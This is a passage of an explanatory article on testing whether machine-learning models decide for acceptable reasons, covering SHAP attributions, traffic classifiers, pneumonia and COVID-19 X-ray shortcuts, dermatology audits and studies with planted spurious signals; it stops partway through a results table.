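# Verifying AI explanations against expert expectations when input domains are large or poorly understood

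## What checking an AI explanation against expert expectations involves

Checking an AI explanation against expert expectations tests whether a machine-learning model reaches its answers for acceptable reasons. A specialist decides what would count as a good reason for an answer, obtains an explanation of why the model gave that answer, and compares the two. Test scores cannot replace this check because they measure only how often a model is right.

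A model is a program that turns an input into an output, such as an X-ray into a diagnosis. It learns its internal settings from examples, called training data, instead of following hand-written rules. Developers usually set some examples aside and measure the finished model on them, which is called a held-out test. These examples normally come from the same source as the training data, so they share its accidental patterns. A model can therefore pass the test by using a spurious signal, which is a feature of the input that accompanies the right answer in the data but has no real connection with it. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) mentions chest X-ray models for COVID-19 that often detected medical devices.

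The input domain is the set of all inputs a model could receive, including inputs that aren't in its training or test data. Coverage is how much of that domain the data represent.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is an account of why a model gave an output, or of what a part of the model does. The most common kind is an attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Other methods relate the output to a concept people use, or identify the training examples that influenced it most. Language models can also write reasons in ordinary sentences. Researchers can look inside a model for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to some kind of input. One tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

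A small example using SHAP shows what attribution scores mean. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In the example, an invented model scores a packet of internet data from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be video. Its two yes-or-no input variables are whether the packet is going to a certain port (a number in its address) and whether it is long. The score is 0 if neither holds, 40 for the port alone, 20 for length alone and 100 for both. Each variable is "yes" for half of all packets, independently of the other, so the average score is 40. SHAP starts from this average, called the base value.

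A packet with both properties scores 100. Learning the port first raises the expected score from 40 to 70, because packets with that port score 40 or 100. Learning the length then adds 30. In the opposite order, the length raises the expected score from 40 to 60 and the port adds 40. SHAP averages each property's contribution over the two orders, so the port gets (30 + 40) / 2 = 35 and the length gets (30 + 20) / 2 = 25. The base value of 40 plus both contributions equals the model's output of 100.

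For any number of variables M, the contribution of variable i is

φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

where S runs over every set of the other variables and v(S) is the expected output when only the variables in S are known. The factorials give the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The variables in this example were independent, but real ones seldom are. Suppose instead that the model ignores length and scores packets with the port 100 and all others 0, and that in the data, packets with the port are always long and all others are short. The base value is 50. Knowing a packet's length is now enough to tell whether it has the port, so by the definition above, length and port get 25 points each, though the model never uses length. Lundberg and Lee also allow a simplification that treats the variables as independent. It correctly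 gives the port 50 points and length 0, but it requires running the model on long packets without the port, which don't exist in the data. That does no harm here, but with a real model, nobody may know whether its behaviour on such inputs means anything.

### The check, step by step

Network traffic classification is a good first case because experts know the domain well. The task is to identify which application, such as Skype or Netflix, produced a stream of packets. Each packet begins with headers, whose fields sit at fixed positions, followed by the payload, or content. Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, the internet standard for one of the main protocols, defines every field of the TCP header bit by bit. The source and destination ports take 16 bits each, and the sequence number, which keeps the data in order, takes 32.

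The expert should first state an expectation, before seeing any explanation. This is easy for the sequence number. Under the standard, a connection's first number should come from a fast-running clock plus a pseudorandom function with a secret key, so it ought to reveal nothing about the application. The expectation for the port is less clear. Ports identify application services under the standard, and early classifiers relied on them, but many applications now use changing or shared ports. Properly encrypted payload bytes should look like random noise, so only their length should help identify the application.

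The next step is to produce an explanation, such as an attribution score for every byte of a packet. The scores mean little until someone relates each byte to its field, and scores for one packet may not represent a whole application. An analyst can average over many packets, but different ways of averaging emphasise different things. An expert then compares the explanation with what they expected. Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, imagine a classifier that recognises encrypted Spotify traffic by its destination port. A network expert might judge the port an accident of that dataset and ask the developers to mask it and retrain the model.

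They also measured how much such accidents can help a model, using data on fifteen applications from ISCX VPN-nonVPN, a widely used benchmark. They identified each flow (the packets of one communication session) only by its source port, destination port and protocol. On average, 87% of an application's identifiers occurred in no other application. Many studies had also split this kind of data randomly by packet, which put packets from the same flow in both the training and the test data. A model's score on such a test partly reflects its ability to recognise flows from training.

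| Model and input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neural network, internet addresses masked | 93.62% |
| Same network, with ports, sequence and acknowledgement numbers also masked at test time | 50.21% |
| Network retrained with all of these masked | 91.12% |
| Simpler model given only the two ports and the sequence number | 93.28% |

The drop to 50.21% shows that the network depended on fields an expert would distrust. The drop may overstate that dependence, because the network had never been given packets with those fields masked. The recovery to 91.12% shows that the network can do nearly as well using other information in the packet, but it doesn't show whether that information is a better basis for its decisions.

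When an explanation disagrees with an expert's expectation, someone has to decide whether the model, the explanation method or the expert is wrong. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, warn against blaming the method by default. If a tumour detector's attribution misses the area that a radiologist outlined, it may be correctly showing that the model relies on a different area. Some decisions also have several equally valid explanations, and for some problems nobody can construct a ground truth, meaning an explanation independently known to be right.

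When an explanation conflicts with an expert's expectations, changing the input can help find out why. Suppose an attribution gives the sequence number a high score and an expert objects. An analyst can replace the number with random values and run the model again on many packets. If the output hardly changes, the attribution is suspect. If it changes a good deal, the model does use the field, and the remaining question is whether the expert is right to object. Testing the model on traffic from a different network can help answer that, because a spurious signal will tend to fail there.

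Experts can be wrong even in a domain with written standards. Cherepanov and colleagues found that only the first bytes of the payload contributed consistently to the predictions, and they considered the rest uninformative because encryption makes it look like noise. But in *SoK*, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) counted 98.9% of the sessions in the ISCX VPN data as unencrypted. The share of unencrypted packets could be quite different, but a sound expectation about encrypted traffic may still not apply to much of this dataset.

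The expectation holds up well for encrypted traffic. Wickramasinghe and colleagues gave a classifier named YaTC the encrypted payloads of single packets from ten websites, and its accuracy was 0.30. With random bytes in place of the real ones, it was 0.31. Both figures are above the 0.10 expected from guessing, but the content of the encrypted bytes evidently added nothing. When the team randomised addresses, ports and other fields that vary by session or over time, average accuracy on two modern datasets fell from 0.93 to 0.68 for YaTC and from 0.91 to 0.59 for a second classifier, ET-BERT.

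Many developers remove a standard list of suspect fields before training. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, object that such a list may not fit the dataset and can discard useful information. Their procedure, which they ran on 19 public datasets, instead ranks the fields by how strongly each is associated with the label. It treats the strongly associated fields only as suspects, then uses knowledge of the protocol to judge whether each association has a real basis.

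### Faithful and plausible explanations

Checking an explanation against an expert's expectations assumes that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model relies on. But the comparison measures plausibility, which is whether the explanation looks right to a person, and a plausible explanation may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for keeping the two apart in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and most later work on the subject follows them. Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation.

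Four combinations are possible:

| | Explanation matches the expectation | Explanation does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The model used an accepted reason for this output | The model used a spurious signal, or a good reason the expert did not know |
| **Unfaithful** | The model's real reason stays hidden behind an acceptable one | The explanation raises a false alarm, or points to the wrong fault |

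The dangerous case is an explanation that matches expert expectations but misrepresents how the model works. A mismatch makes experts investigate, which usually exposes any false alarm, but they stop checking after a match. If a traffic classifier relies on sequence numbers while its attribution highlights a sensible part of the packet, the expert approves it and the faulty classifier is deployed. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that situation.

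Showing that people work better with an AI's explanations doesn't establish that the explanations are true. In one thought experiment, a system highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon get better at telling good answers from bad, even though every highlight would be false as an account of the model.

Written explanations are especially prone to this problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) notes that a language model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate access to how it reached that answer. The paper also cites studies in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. A doctor may spot flawed reasoning behind terminology that impresses a layperson, but is much less likely to notice when the explanation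 gives the textbook reason and the model used another, because the textbook reason is what the doctor expects.

A match between an explanation and expert expectations is evidence only to the extent that it would not have appeared if the model had been relying on something else. Some methods fail this test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) refers to earlier work on methods that give the same explanation even after someone has replaced the model's learned settings with random ones. Such an explanation carries no information about the model, even if it matches what experts expect.

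Researchers still disagree about how to test faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies, each with its own assumptions. A common one is to delete the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, deletion works poorly on language models because a model may still predict the sentiment of a text that has lost all its emotional words, and because an odd-looking input can itself change the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes another proxy, in which an observer tries to predict the model's answer to a slightly altered question, with and without the explanation. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions.

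Part of the dispute is over what the word means. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces it to different views of which facts about a model an explanation has to get right. In the second SHAP example, for instance, the 25 points for length correctly describe what can be inferred about the score from the length, but misdescribe what the model computes.

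Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between models, tasks and regions of the input domain. That view seems more useful for large domains, but it limits how far test results can be generalized. If an attribution method passes every deletion test on common inputs, that is a reason to trust it on those inputs, but the result may not hold for rare ones.

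How much an unfaithful match matters also depends on what the explanation is for. Biecek and Samek separate explanations that justify decisions to users from explanations that question models. A bank customer who wants to know why a loan application failed needs a simple, understandable explanation. A developer looking for faults needs one that is faithful to the model, however complicated. Biecek and Samek think the field has put too much effort into the first kind, and that reviewers' demands for user studies have added to the imbalance by delaying tools meant only for specialists. They accept that many applications involve both. Someone checking an explanation against expert expectations can stop at the first match if the goal is to justify the model, but must look for inputs where the match fails if the goal is to question it.

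### Three difficulties with the input domain

An input domain may be too large to cover. Thirty yes-or-no variables allow 2³⁰, or about a billion, different inputs. A dataset of 10,000 distinct examples contains fewer than one in 100,000 of them, and ten more variables would multiply the number of inputs by 1,024. Network packets have far more possible inputs, since the two ports and the sequence number alone come to 64 bits, or about 18 billion billion combinations, before any of the payload. The number of combinations also makes explanations hard to compute. An exact SHAP calculation for thirty variables involves about a billion sets of variables, so in practice people estimate the scores from a sample.

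Testing can still work when the input domain is large, because many of the possible inputs will never occur and a model can learn a regularity without seeing every instance of it. If a model makes no errors on 10,000 test examples drawn at random, its error rate on inputs from the same source is probably below 0.03% (with 95% confidence). This result does not guarantee that the model is right on any particular input outside the sample, or on inputs from another source. Where one bad output would be serious, an expert can write the expectation as a specification, a precise rule that the outputs must obey. A program can then search the domain for a counterexample, which is a concrete input on which the model breaks the rule.

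Empty regions are a separate problem, and even a small domain can have them. With only two variables, a combination of values may never appear in the data, and some regions of the Christchurch earthquake data are nearly empty in this way. More examples from the same source will not fill the gap. The network benchmarks have a similar gap in time. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that datasets from before 2018 contain traffic under outdated encryption methods and do not reflect the current standard, TLS 1.3. A model still produces an output for an input in an empty region, and an attribution method still produces scores for it. An expert may know what the reasons should be there, but no recorded cases exist to show whether the model's answers are right.

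The third difficulty is that experts may not know which variables matter, so they have no expectation to check the explanation against. Having plenty of data does not solve this. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two models that both track a phenomenon perfectly, though only one shares the phenomenon's structure. Both can have perfectly faithful explanations, so a scientist who has only one of the models cannot tell from its accuracy and explanation which one it is. For example, if two substances in the blood always rise together, a model may predict a disease equally well from either, and a faithful attribution will correctly identify the one it uses. Finding out whether that substance has anything to do with the disease takes an experiment that changes one substance without the other.

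## How doctors caught wrong reasons in pneumonia and COVID-19 models

Doctors often cannot run an experiment that changes only one factor, because it would mean withholding treatment from patients. Anyone checking a medical model then has to rely on what people already know about the disease and how hospitals work.

### A pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of its methods produced readable if-then rules. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

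The rule described the data correctly, though it looked wrong because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below that of other pneumonia patients. None of the 46 variables in their dataset records intensive care, so a model trained on it attributes the effect of the treatment to asthma.

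A held-out test could not expose the mistake, because the test patients had received the same care and following the rule improved a model's score. Using the model in practice would have led doctors to send asthma patients home without the care that had kept earlier patients alive.

Catching this took knowledge of both asthma and hospital practice. A doctor who knows what asthma does to the lungs will distrust the rule, but explaining where the rule came from required knowing how hospitals treated these patients.

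The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but nobody could see the reasons for their predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted variables. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers still rejected the networks. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, which they could remove by, for example, retraining without asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might contain similar mistakes nobody had thought of. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get more intensive treatment and so appear in the data as low-risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression, in which anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

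Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a more flexible kind of readable model. It calculates a patient's risk as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to log odds (the logarithm of the odds of dying), β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one variable and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of variables. The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. The team trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a less readable method that combines many decision trees.

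An expert can check this model by looking at 56 graphs, one for each variable and one for each of ten pairs of variables. These graphs are the model's calculation, so they don't raise the doubts about faithfulness that attribution methods do. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. An expert can delete it or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Because every graph averages zero over the training patients, deleting one does not change the model's average score. Developers can also set in advance whether a variable may only raise or only lower the output.

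Neither edit fully fixes the model. Deleting the graph makes the model treat asthma as neutral, although asthma is harmful to patients who don't get intensive care. To redraw the graph, an expert has to decide how much risk asthma adds, and the data are little help because most of the asthma patients got that care. Other variables, such as wheezing, might still carry part of the effect.

The graphs revealed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and the team suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care. The model also gives a risk for every heart rate between 40 and 120, although no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently entered normal rates as zero. For some other graphs, nobody had a firm expectation. Risk jumped slightly at ages 67 and 86, for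 example, and the team could only guess why. They suggested that retirement might change people's activity or health insurance.

This kind of review gets harder as models grow. A second model, which predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had 4,456 terms. The team examined only the six most important terms for each of three patients, so they could easily have missed a mistake affecting an unusual group of patients.

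### COVID-19 models that recognised where an X-ray came from

Researchers have to explain image models indirectly, because a graph of a single variable would show the effect of one pixel, which means nothing to a doctor. In 2020, many teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built models in the same way to find out what such models relied on. Their study, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

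They built their first dataset in the usual way, from 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19, all from one American hospital, and 408 with COVID-19, which other researchers had collected from scientific papers and websites. Every systematic difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly, so a model could score well just by recognising the source.

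In the second dataset, a single hospital had supplied the 96,270 images without the disease and several hospitals the 1,596 images with it, at different times. The X-ray beam had also passed through the patient from front to back in 58.1% of the positive images and only 4.7% of the negative ones. The dataset had looked safer because all of its images came from the Valencia region of Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues tested each model on new images from its own sources and then on the other dataset:

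| Training data | AUC, same sources | AUC, other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital and published images | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so the first model's advantage over guessing fell by about half, from 0.49 to 0.26. The team looked for other explanations, but simpler models showed a similar drop. The drop also persisted when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so normal-looking lungs in some infected patients could not fully explain it.

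The drop showed that something was wrong without showing what it was. To find out, the team made attribution maps, which colour each pixel by its score. Their method, Expected Gradients, scores pixel i of an image x as

φ(i) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

The average covers many reference images x′, here X-rays without COVID-19, and blends of each reference with the real image as α goes from 0 to 1. The derivative measures how much the output f responds to a small change in the pixel. A pixel scores highly if it differs from the references and the output is sensitive to it across these blends.

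Some maps highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart and laterality markers, the letters that show which side is the patient's left or right. The map for one COVID-19 patient's X-ray highlighted only the diaphragm.

Such a map is grounds for suspicion but not proof, because it shows where the output is sensitive without showing what about that place matters, and it may not reflect the model accurately. The team therefore swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and ran the model again. The positive image's log odds of COVID-19 fell from 10.00 to 4.37. The negative image's rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised its probability from about one in a million to roughly one in two.

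Any alteration to an image might change a neural network's output, so the team also swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more.

The positive image still had a probability of about 99% after the exchange, so the model was clearly using other things as well. One was the position of the shoulders, which tended to sit higher in the positive images. When the team moved the shoulders of a negative image into its top corners, the log odds rose by about 6.5.

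To look for signals that the maps might have missed, the team trained more networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and positive X-rays into convincing negative ones. These networks altered markers and image borders, but they also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. The X-rays evidently contained real signs of disease that a model could learn, but the team concluded that these signs accounted for only a minority of the models' performance.

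The team needed knowledge from outside the model and the maps to tell that the model should look at the lungs rather than the markers. Some of it came from radiologists, who know how COVID-19 changes the lungs and don't routinely look for it in the diaphragm or at the edges of the image. The team also had to know that the markers differed between the data sources, which explained why a model would use them.

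Some regions are harder to judge. DeGrave and colleagues counted the outline of the heart among the suspicious areas, while *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* lists the heart margins as clinically relevant. The maps in that benchmark also highlighted heart-monitor wires and breathing tubes. A breathing tube indicates serious illness, but a model that relies on it has only picked up a decision doctors had already made, much as with the asthma rule.

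Whether a reason is good also depends on the question being asked. In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave imagines a model that classifies a patient as elderly and therefore predicts a higher risk of COVID-19. The association may be real, but a doctor who asks for a reading of an X-ray expects it to be based on signs of disease. Testing at a new hospital may not expose this kind of shortcut, because the same association may hold there. Janizek says in the same article that a model can seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that its problems become clear only over many.

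These models are now obsolete, and even in 2021 DeGrave thought they were rarely or never used in clinics, since doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. The two students' advice in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* is still useful. They recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images, and that clinicians help list the likely confounders, meaning outside factors that vary with the diagnosis.

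### Correcting a model once someone knows the wrong reason

A neural network has no marker graph to delete. Developers can change its training instead. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross and colleagues, 2017) penalises a model for relying on parts of the input that an expert has marked as irrelevant. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors. With the penalty, the loss becomes

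L = L_pred + λ × Σₙ Σ_d ( M_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk )²

L_pred is the ordinary loss. For each training example n and each input variable d, such as a pixel, the expert sets M to 1 if the variable is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the sum of the logarithms of the predicted probabilities ŷ over all classes k responds to a small change in that variable. Squaring it penalises sensitivity in either direction. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty, and *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) relays advice to choose λ so that the two parts of the loss are of similar size. For a COVID-19 model, M would be 1 wherever a laterality marker appears in a training image.

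Someone has to know about the markers before masking them, just as someone had to recognise that the asthma graph was wrong before editing it. Penalising the model for using the markers also doesn't stop it from using the shoulders, and may even make it rely on them more, because the loss treats an unmasked shortcut the same as the lungs.

*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), a longer account of the method, describes what to do when no such knowledge is available. The developers train one model, mask whatever it relied on, and train another, so that it has to fit the same data differently. Repeating this produces a set of models that make their predictions for different reasons. An expert still has to pick the right model, but no longer has to think of every wrong reason in advance.

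Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, doubt that the penalty is worth using. They argue that if developers know the spurious signal, removing it from the data is simpler and more effective. Penalizing a wrong reason does not teach the model a right one, and the two parts of the loss can pull the model's settings in opposite directions and stall training.

In one method, an expert marks the region that justifies the label, such as the beak that distinguishes two similar species of bird. Training then alternates between reducing ordinary prediction errors and adjusting a middle layer of the network so that its activity on the whole image resembles its activity on the marked region alone.

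Tao and Shokri did not trust attribution maps to show whether this worked. They trained models to tell simple drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round heads. They then tested the models on plain triangles and circles, which kept only the intended reason, the shape of the head. Each entry in the table is the average accuracy of 30 models.

| Training images | Labels only | Penalty from Ross and colleagues | Tao and Shokri's method |
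|---|---|---|---|
| 50, balanced | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 100, balanced | 62.3% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| 1,000, balanced | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |
| 1,000, only a tenth of them foxes | 83.4% | 82.4% | 82.5% |

The method did much better when there were few images, but its advantage disappeared in the last row. The drawings are also far simpler than X-rays, and the expert must know the right reason and be able to draw a box around it. On a chest X-ray, the box would contain the lungs. Differences in exposure or image processing affect the lungs as well as the edges, so a model could use the right region and still be recognising the image's source.

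### Auditing skin-cancer models with generated images

Attribution maps have the same weakness. A map can show that a diagnosis depends on a mole, but not whether it depends on the mole's colour, its texture or the lighting. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by having dermatologists compare generated images.

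Researchers audited five skin-cancer classifiers, two of them smartphone apps for the public. For each classifier, they trained a generative model to make two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant. They designed the training so that the versions would differ only in ways that affected the rating. Two dermatologists, working separately and without knowing which version was which, judged which looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. Together they gave thousands of responses.

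The most common difference was darker pigmentation of the mole or other lesion, and some classifiers responded to irregular pigment patterns. Dermatologists treat both as warning signs. But ratings also depended on hair, brown spots and pinkness in the surrounding skin. ModelDerm, an academic classifier, rated darker lesions as less dangerous in images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Its training data contained no dermatoscope images.

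The pink tint was easy to test because software can shift an image's colour without changing anything else. The team did this to all 20,260 images in one dataset. As the generated pairs had suggested, a classifier called DeepDerm rated pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma, one of the apps, rated them as more malignant. The same mole could therefore get a different rating under different lighting or with a different camera.

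Even specialists may be unsure whether an unexpected reason is wrong. In an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Roxana Daneshjou, a co-author of the audit, calls the link between hairiness and melanoma risk incorrect. The audit's wording is more cautious, because hair may indicate where on the body a mole is. Brown spots may reflect years of sun exposure, a real risk factor, although no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma uses them.

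Agreement with the dermatologists was also a poor guide to accuracy. Scanoma agreed with them most closely about which image in a pair looked malignant, but other classifiers diagnosed more accurately.

The audit could find only what two dermatologists noticed and could put into words, so it might have missed changes that were too subtle to see but had a large effect on the rating. Where the generated skin was darker, the team couldn't tell whether the classifier was responding to skin tone or to poor light. Researchers have continued to use generated images to explain models, including in pathology (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*).

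### A lymphoma classifier that grades its own diagnoses

*Self-explaining artificial intelligence for the classification of B cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma* (Thrun, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowXAI, another model that experts can read directly. It helps diagnose a group of blood cancers from flow cytometry, in which a laboratory tags proteins on the surface of blood cells with fluorescent antibodies and measures tens of thousands of cells in each tube.

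FlowXAI breaks the diagnosis into levels that follow clinical priorities. For each level and each tube of blood, a separate set of learned rules picks out groups of cells by thresholds on their proteins. A decision tree combines the results into a diagnosis, which a specialist can trace back to particular cells and thresholds.

The system also scores each diagnosis from 0 to 1 by how far the rule sets agree. It labels a diagnosis "confident" at exactly 0 or 1, "probable" at other scores up to 0.2 or from 0.8, and "challenging" in between.

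A separate step screens samples before training. It plots every pair of measured proteins, divides each plot into nine rectangles and calculates the share of cells in each rectangle. With eleven proteins, this gives 55 pairs and 495 rectangles. Samples that differ too much from the typical pattern stay out of the training data, and the system can flag them for review.

In tests on 19,493 blood samples, FlowXAI performed about as well as an earlier neural network with roughly a hundredth of the training samples. It did better than the network on the diagnoses it graded as confident. This advantage is less impressive if those were the easy cases, which the network may also have got right.

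The grades measure agreement, not correctness. Several sets of rules trained on the 1990s pneumonia data would probably have agreed that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the diagnosis would have counted as confident. A specialist would have had to read the rules to notice the problem.

The team also tried FlowXAI on data from a second centre that used different antibodies, but trained new models there on 200 samples at a time. The test therefore shows that the method can work elsewhere, but not whether a model trained at one centre would work at another. All the data came from past cases, and Thrun and colleagues want trials in current practice before anyone relies on the system. Flow cytometry alone cannot reliably identify some lymphomas, whichever antibodies a laboratory uses, and for most types a definite diagnosis also requires a tissue biopsy.

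## Planted signals that reviewers were not told about

Nobody knows how many wrong reasons the reviews of those medical models missed, because nobody has a full list of what the models relied on. Researchers can get around this by planting a signal in the training data themselves. They then know what a correct explanation looks like, and can test whether someone who hasn't heard about the signal would find it. (They also plant hidden behaviours in language models for the same purpose.)

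In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis. The engineer doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag on the X-rays. The team wanted to know whether common explanation methods would reveal the problem.

### Building models with a known fault

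The study used three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and distinguishing ten dog breeds. In each task, the researchers planted a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. The signal appeared in only one class. Among the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag appeared only on those of children who had not reached puberty.

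A model might ignore a planted signal, so the team measured how strongly each model depended on it. Their spurious score is

spurious score = P( f(x + c) = j, given f(x) ≠ j )

where f(x) is the model's answer for an image x without the signal, x + c is the same image with the signal added, and j is the class that the signal accompanied in training. In other words, the score is the share of images from other predicted classes that switch to class j when the signal appears. The team called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. These limits leave out models that depend on a signal only moderately, which are probably harder to catch.

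They tested three kinds of explanation. Four attribution methods coloured the pixels of the image. Gradient measures how much the output responds to a small change in each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages this over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients works like Expected Gradients but uses a single black image as the reference. Guided Backprop traces the output back through the network, keeping only positive contributions. TCAV, a concept method, measured how sensitive the model's prediction of a class was to concepts that the user supplied as sets of example images. Influence functions ranked the training images by how much each affected the model's error on a given test image.

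### What the explanations revealed

The team defined three measures of an explanation method. E is an explanation from the normal or the spurious model, G is the ground truth (a map that highlights only the signal), and S is the similarity of two explanations:

- Known signal: S( E_spurious(x + c), G ). A high value means that the method points to the signal when the image contains it.
- Cause for concern: S( E_spurious(x), E_normal(x) ). This compares the two models on an image without the signal. A high value means that nothing in the explanation would warn a reviewer.
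- False alarm: S( E_normal(x + c), E_spurious(x + c) ). A high value means that a sound model's explanation looks like a faulty one's. A variant compares the normal model's map with G instead.

For attribution maps, S is the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. On the scale the team used, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the tag in the hand X-rays:

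| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, compared with G | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The results in the first row are fairly good, since someone who suspects the tag and looks at the map for a tagged image will usually see it highlighted. But in the last row, maps of a model that ignores the tag often highlight it too. In the dog photographs, Gradient maps resembled G slightly more for normal models (0.76) than for spurious models (0.71), so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the model relied on it.

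The second row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that the methods do not reveal an unknown signal, yet three of the four values are between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on their own scale. So the maps of normal and spurious models did differ, even on images without the tag. But the engineer in their example has only one model. Without a clean model for comparison, they would have no reason to suspect a tag from an odd-looking map of an untagged hand. Two clean models trained from different random starting points might also produce different maps, so anyone attributing the difference to the tag would first need to compare such models as a baseline.

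The blur was hard to find even for someone who knew about it. Its known-signal values ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across all tasks and attribution methods.

If the user had listed them as concepts, TCAV could pick out the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When the list contained only the parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, a statistical test found no difference between the scores of normal and spurious models. TCAV did raise fewer false alarms than the attribution maps. The team also tried a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

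Influence functions had a similar limitation. When a test image had a tag, the training images that most influenced a spurious model tended to have tags too, but a reviewer would have to choose a tagged test image and notice the pattern. One common quality check counts how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image, and it could mislead reviewers because spurious models did better on it.

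### What 200 reviewers decided

The team then asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed model. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Each participant saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team told only one of two groups that there might be spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

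| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
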